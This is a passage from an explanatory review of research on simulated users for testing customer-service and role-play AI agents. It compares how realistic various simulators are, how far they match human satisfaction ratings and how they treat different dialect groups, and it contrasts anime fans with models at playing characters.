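For the fifth part, which concerns outcomes, the researchers group tasks by difficulty and, for each group, find the gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. The average gap is the calibration error, and the score is 100 × (1 − calibration error). The sixth part measures how closely the simulator's answers to a survey about the agent match the participants' answers.

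| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Outcomes | Survey | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| CoSER-8B | 37.8 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 89.1 | 63.3 | 67.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |

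People scored 92.7, short of a perfect score, because the researchers compared separate groups of participants, and people differ too. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, at 76.0. Newer and more capable models weren't reliably better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

The simulators differed from people most in style. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. In the air purifier task, one participant identified himself with a name and a postcode, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o gave explanations in full sentences and finished in three. In another task, when the agent brought up the wrong booking, the participant repeated "Wrong reservation", whereas GPT-4o apologised and moved on to a different request.

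These habits make the agent's job easier. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, according to τ-bench's automatic database check. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. A developer who tested only with the most favourable simulators would overestimate the agent's success rate by about 14 percentage points.

The automatic check is a poor guide to what participants thought. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. The simulators' survey answers were also a poor guide. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a question with only three possible answers.

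The index compares averages, so a simulator could match people's average politeness without reproducing the mix of curt and effusive customers. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) addresses this by grouping behaviour into clusters and comparing how real and simulated users are distributed across them. Another weakness is that the reaction score in the τ-bench study counts expressions of frustration anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

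More importantly for companion apps, this is a study of customer service. The participants were Americans playing customers with assigned goals, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to open-ended social conversation. Revealing an order number too early, for example, isn't an error that can occur when somebody wants to talk to Lena after a bad day. Excessive politeness and patience could still distort a role-play test, but nobody can estimate the size of that distortion from airline bookings.

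### Good rankings from unrealistic users

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about simulators. 107 crowd workers held 909 conversations with nine AI assistants, which either tutored them through a maths problem or helped them write a document. The workers rated each assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users in new conversations with the same assistants, and a second instance of GPT-4o rated the assistants' performance.

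The researchers compared the two sets of ratings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both give the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. With a basic prompt, the correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator also had a profile of the user. For tutoring, the most useful profile described how the person interacted, such as how often they asked for clarification. For documents, adding the person's writing style and preferences helped. The simulated conversations cost less than 3% as much as those with people.

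Dou and colleagues calculated these correlations over 27 groups of conversations, such as one assistant's sessions on problems of one difficulty level. Averaging removes much of the variation between users, which was large. Two people who worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant rated it differently 85.3% of the time. The correlations therefore support using simulators to compare assistants, but not to predict how a particular person will rate one.

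The profiles may also have given the simulators more help than a developer could normally provide. GPT-4o extracted each profile from the real conversation that the simulator was about to replay. If a student kept asking for clarification because the tutor was confusing, the profile would describe a student who often asks for clarification, and so would partly reflect the tutor's quality. Building each profile from the person's conversations with other assistants would be a stricter test. The task was also fairly easy in one respect, because the nine assistants ranged from GPT-4o down to two small Phi-3 models. In document writing, only the Phi-3 models received clearly different ratings.

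Even with profiles, the simulated users wrote longer messages than real people did. Their tutoring messages averaged 23.5 words, compared with 15.5 for real students and 89.5 for a simulator without a profile. In document writing, their messages averaged 58.2 words, compared with 32.6 for real users.

A simulator can rank agents correctly despite such differences if they affect every agent about equally. Suppose three agents succeed with 70%, 60% and 50% of real users, and an overly helpful simulator adds 14 points to each. This would inflate the success rates without changing the agents' order. In a related example from the τ-bench study, the agent's success rates came out about right although the simulated customer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, behaved very differently from a person. The calibration error was 0.081, the same as between groups of people, but the simulated customer's overall index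 was only 60.3, one of the lowest.

The ranking can go wrong when the simulator's errors favour one kind of agent. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, found such errors using 2,790 real conversations between customers of a Chinese matchmaking service and its AI sales agent. Chen gave a simulator each real conversation up to some point and asked it for the customer's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

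The simulated messages averaged 0.09 points higher than the real ones for customers who eventually paid, and 0.40 points higher for those who didn't. The real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of the sampled messages and considered the purchase in 21.9%, while the simulated ones resisted in 13.5% and considered it in 40.1%. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers weighed up the offer, compared with 45% of real ones. A pushy agent would therefore look more effective than it is, and could rank above one that is better at noticing when a customer has had enough.

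Companion apps also have users who lose interest. A simulator that never stops asking Lena questions can't show which agent would have bored a real user by the fifth message, and it may favour agents that talk at length.

### Training simulators on real conversations

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person can make it less realistic. On 50 τ-bench tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, and the share of its messages with polite phrases fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But its rate of uncertain phrases rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and it used emotional language less often. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Chen had a similar result. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest made the average more realistic,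 but largely by making the eventual buyers too reluctant.

*Back in Style* (2026) proposes defining a persona by how often particular stylistic features appear, so that the instructions don't depend on how a model interprets words like "impatient". This would make the instructions easier to check, though the work is a pilot study with customer-service agents.

Zhu and colleagues trained user simulators on people's own chats. Five volunteers each wrote about 1,000 messages to a role-playing agent, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a Qwen model for each volunteer. The training included the points where the volunteer had ended a conversation. To test a simulator, the researchers took a conversation it hadn't seen and had it write the volunteer's next message. They then gave a model judge the real and simulated messages and asked it to pick the human one.

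The trained simulators fooled the judge 56% of the time on average, where 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell the difference. A general model prompted to play the user fooled it 18% of the time, or 24% with a written profile of the person. Before training, the Qwen model almost never fooled the judge.

This is a large improvement, but a rate above 50% isn't a sign of extra realism. For one volunteer, the judge preferred the simulator's message 68% of the time, so its criteria for human writing didn't fit that volunteer very well. Model judges also need to be treated with caution because, in *MIRRORBENCH*, Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that simulators could score highly with them while still differing from people in variety of vocabulary. Changing the judge could also change the ranking of closely matched simulators.

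The fooling test also relies on a fixed history, the weakness that PALATE was meant to remove. The simulator continues a real person's messages, so much of the human style is already there for it to copy. In the benchmark, it has to continue its own messages, and small oddities could build up over a long conversation. The volunteers had also talked to only one agent, based on DeepSeek V4 Flash, so even a simulator that imitates their writing style well can only guess how they would react to a much colder or funnier agent.

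General user models are trained on data from many people, with mixed results. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports that one such model, UserLM, was trained on 384,000 human conversations with the roles reversed. When Zhou and colleagues tested UserLM-8B on τ-bench, it scored higher than GPT-4o on reacting to errors (80.0 against 72.4) but lower on most other measures, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The other three specialised models they tested had overall scores between 46.9 and 67.2, all below the best prompted models.

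The four specialised models are small, with around 8 billion parameters, but size doesn't fully explain their results. The general model Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.5, higher than all of them. One of the four, HumanLike-7B, is Qwen2.5-7B trained to sound more human, and it scored only 59.8. Zhou and colleagues think the specialised models struggled to follow the detailed instructions in customer-service tasks. If so, they might do better in casual role-play, where the user doesn't have to get details such as a reservation number right. PALATE's simulators had no such instructions, so their success doesn't contradict the τ-bench results.

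### What the volunteers liked

Besides realistic messages, PALATE needs a way to judge whether the user would have been satisfied. The five volunteers had rated every reply they received, so Zhu and colleagues could compare a judge's ratings with those of people using a role-playing agent. They took pairs of replies from the same conversation that the volunteer had rated differently and checked whether the judge ranked them in the same order.

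When the judge scored replies on general qualities, such as fluency and fit with the character, it agreed with the volunteer 48.0% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The researchers then had a model write a separate scoring guide for each volunteer, based on that volunteer's earlier ratings. One guide gave higher scores for concrete progress in the story, and another for awkward restraint. With these guides, agreement rose to 55.1%, and to 61.3% when the judge also saw how the volunteer had responded to the reply.

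The general marks might still separate a good agent from a bad one. All the replies came from a single agent, and most ratings were high, so the judge often had to tell a slightly better reply from a good one. But the result is a reason to be cautious about tests that pick an agent's best reply in a conversation and assume that the user would agree. Even the personal guides were only modestly accurate, and in the benchmark the response after each reply comes from a simulator, so the 61.3% may not carry over.

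PALATE's results for 16 agents suggest that individual taste matters. Qwen3-Max had the highest estimated satisfaction for one user, at 4.37 out of 5, but scored only 2.83 for another, behind 12 other agents. Four different agents came first for at least one of the five users. CoSER-Llama-3.1-70B, which specialises in role-play, came last overall. The study's most important gap is that no people have ranked all 16 agents, so these results remain predictions about five volunteers.

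### One simulated customer for everybody

A simulator may also represent some groups of people better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent and participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The American participants spoke either Standard American English or African American Vernacular English.

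| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

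The calibration error is again the average gap, in percentage points, between the agent's success rates with people and with the simulator. It was nearly twice as large for speakers of African American Vernacular English as for speakers of Standard American English. The difference in the agent's success between the two groups was statistically significant after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%.

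Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same set of simulated results. The table shows that the agent served some people worse, which a test with one generic customer would have missed. It isn't evidence that models are bad at writing African American Vernacular English, because the simulator wasn't meant to imitate any of these groups. The differences between countries are less certain. Success rates didn't differ significantly, and with about 40 participants per country, chance could account for some of the variation in calibration error.

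The study's claim that simulators underestimate success on the hardest tasks should also be treated with caution. The researchers classed a task as hardest if the agent had failed it in all five simulated runs, and people then succeeded 30.8% of the time. Some of the five failures were probably bad luck, so new simulated runs would likely score above zero too.

In role-play, where success depends more on tone than on a database entry, differences in dialect and manners could matter at least as much. Lena may respond very differently to a user who normally speaks bluntly than to one who says "please". Neither television scripts nor a single simulated user would show this, and PALATE's five volunteers are too few to represent different groups.

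### When people play the character

Both kinds of benchmark tend to use human performance as the standard for agents. *LLMs vs. Chinese Anime Enthusiasts* tested this standard by having people do the agent's job. In its dataset, ChatAnime, 20 fans each played an anime character they knew well and answered 60 simulated users with everyday troubles, such as a student eating alone in a canteen. GPT-4o wrote the users' messages, including a follow-up to each first answer. Ten models played the same characters, and model judges chose the best five for comparison with the fans.

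Forty fans then rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them, and nobody rated their own. They also looked at ten answers at a time from the same source and rated their variety.

| Who played the character | Role-play | Emotional support | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.95 | 4.13 | 2.93 |
| Fans | 3.79 | 3.93 | 3.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.72 | 4.01 | 3.01 |
| Qwen-Max | 3.70 | 4.05 | 3.18 |
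| GPT-4.1 | 3.62 | 3.99 | 3.57 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 3.51 | 3.92 | 3.48 |

Only DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than the fans at role-play, although the paper concludes that leading models surpass fans at both role-play and emotional support. At emotional support, four of the five models scored higher than the fans, and Doubao scored almost as high as them. These are 2025 models, so current ones might do better.

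The conditions favoured the models in some ways. The models received detailed profiles from an online anime encyclopedia and instructions to offer comfort or practical guidance by drawing on the character's past. The fans had roughly the same instructions, but each had to write 120 answers of 50 to 150 words, for 600 yuan in total. A tired fan may leave out a reference that a model given the encyclopedia entry will include. The raters were also not in the situations described, such as eating alone in a canteen, and an answer that looks supportive to an onlooker may not comfort the person who needs it.

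The fans' answers were clearly more varied than the models', although a single fan wrote all the answers for each character. When playing Taiga, a short-tempered schoolgirl, DeepSeek-V3, Claude and Qwen-Max often opened with "Hmph!" or "Idiot!". One such answer can be an excellent impression of her. A user who keeps hearing the same opening will probably tire of it, but a benchmark that scores each reply separately won't detect the repetition.

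ChatAnime's result weakens the case for treating a human-written line as the best possible answer. If raters who know a character can prefer a model's reply to a fan's, a test that penalises every departure from a human line will sometimes penalise an improvement. The fans were amateurs, however, and professional screenwriters may be harder to beat. Students in EmoCharacter preferred the original *Friends* lines to GPT-3.5's replies, though that model is much older than those in ChatAnime.

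A set of human replies can also serve as a standard for variety. A developer could check whether an agent's replies as Lena are as varied as those of writers and fans, and whether raters find them as true to her. The agent would not be penalized for writing a better line than the writers did, but it would score badly if it answered every piece of bad news with "Lovely".
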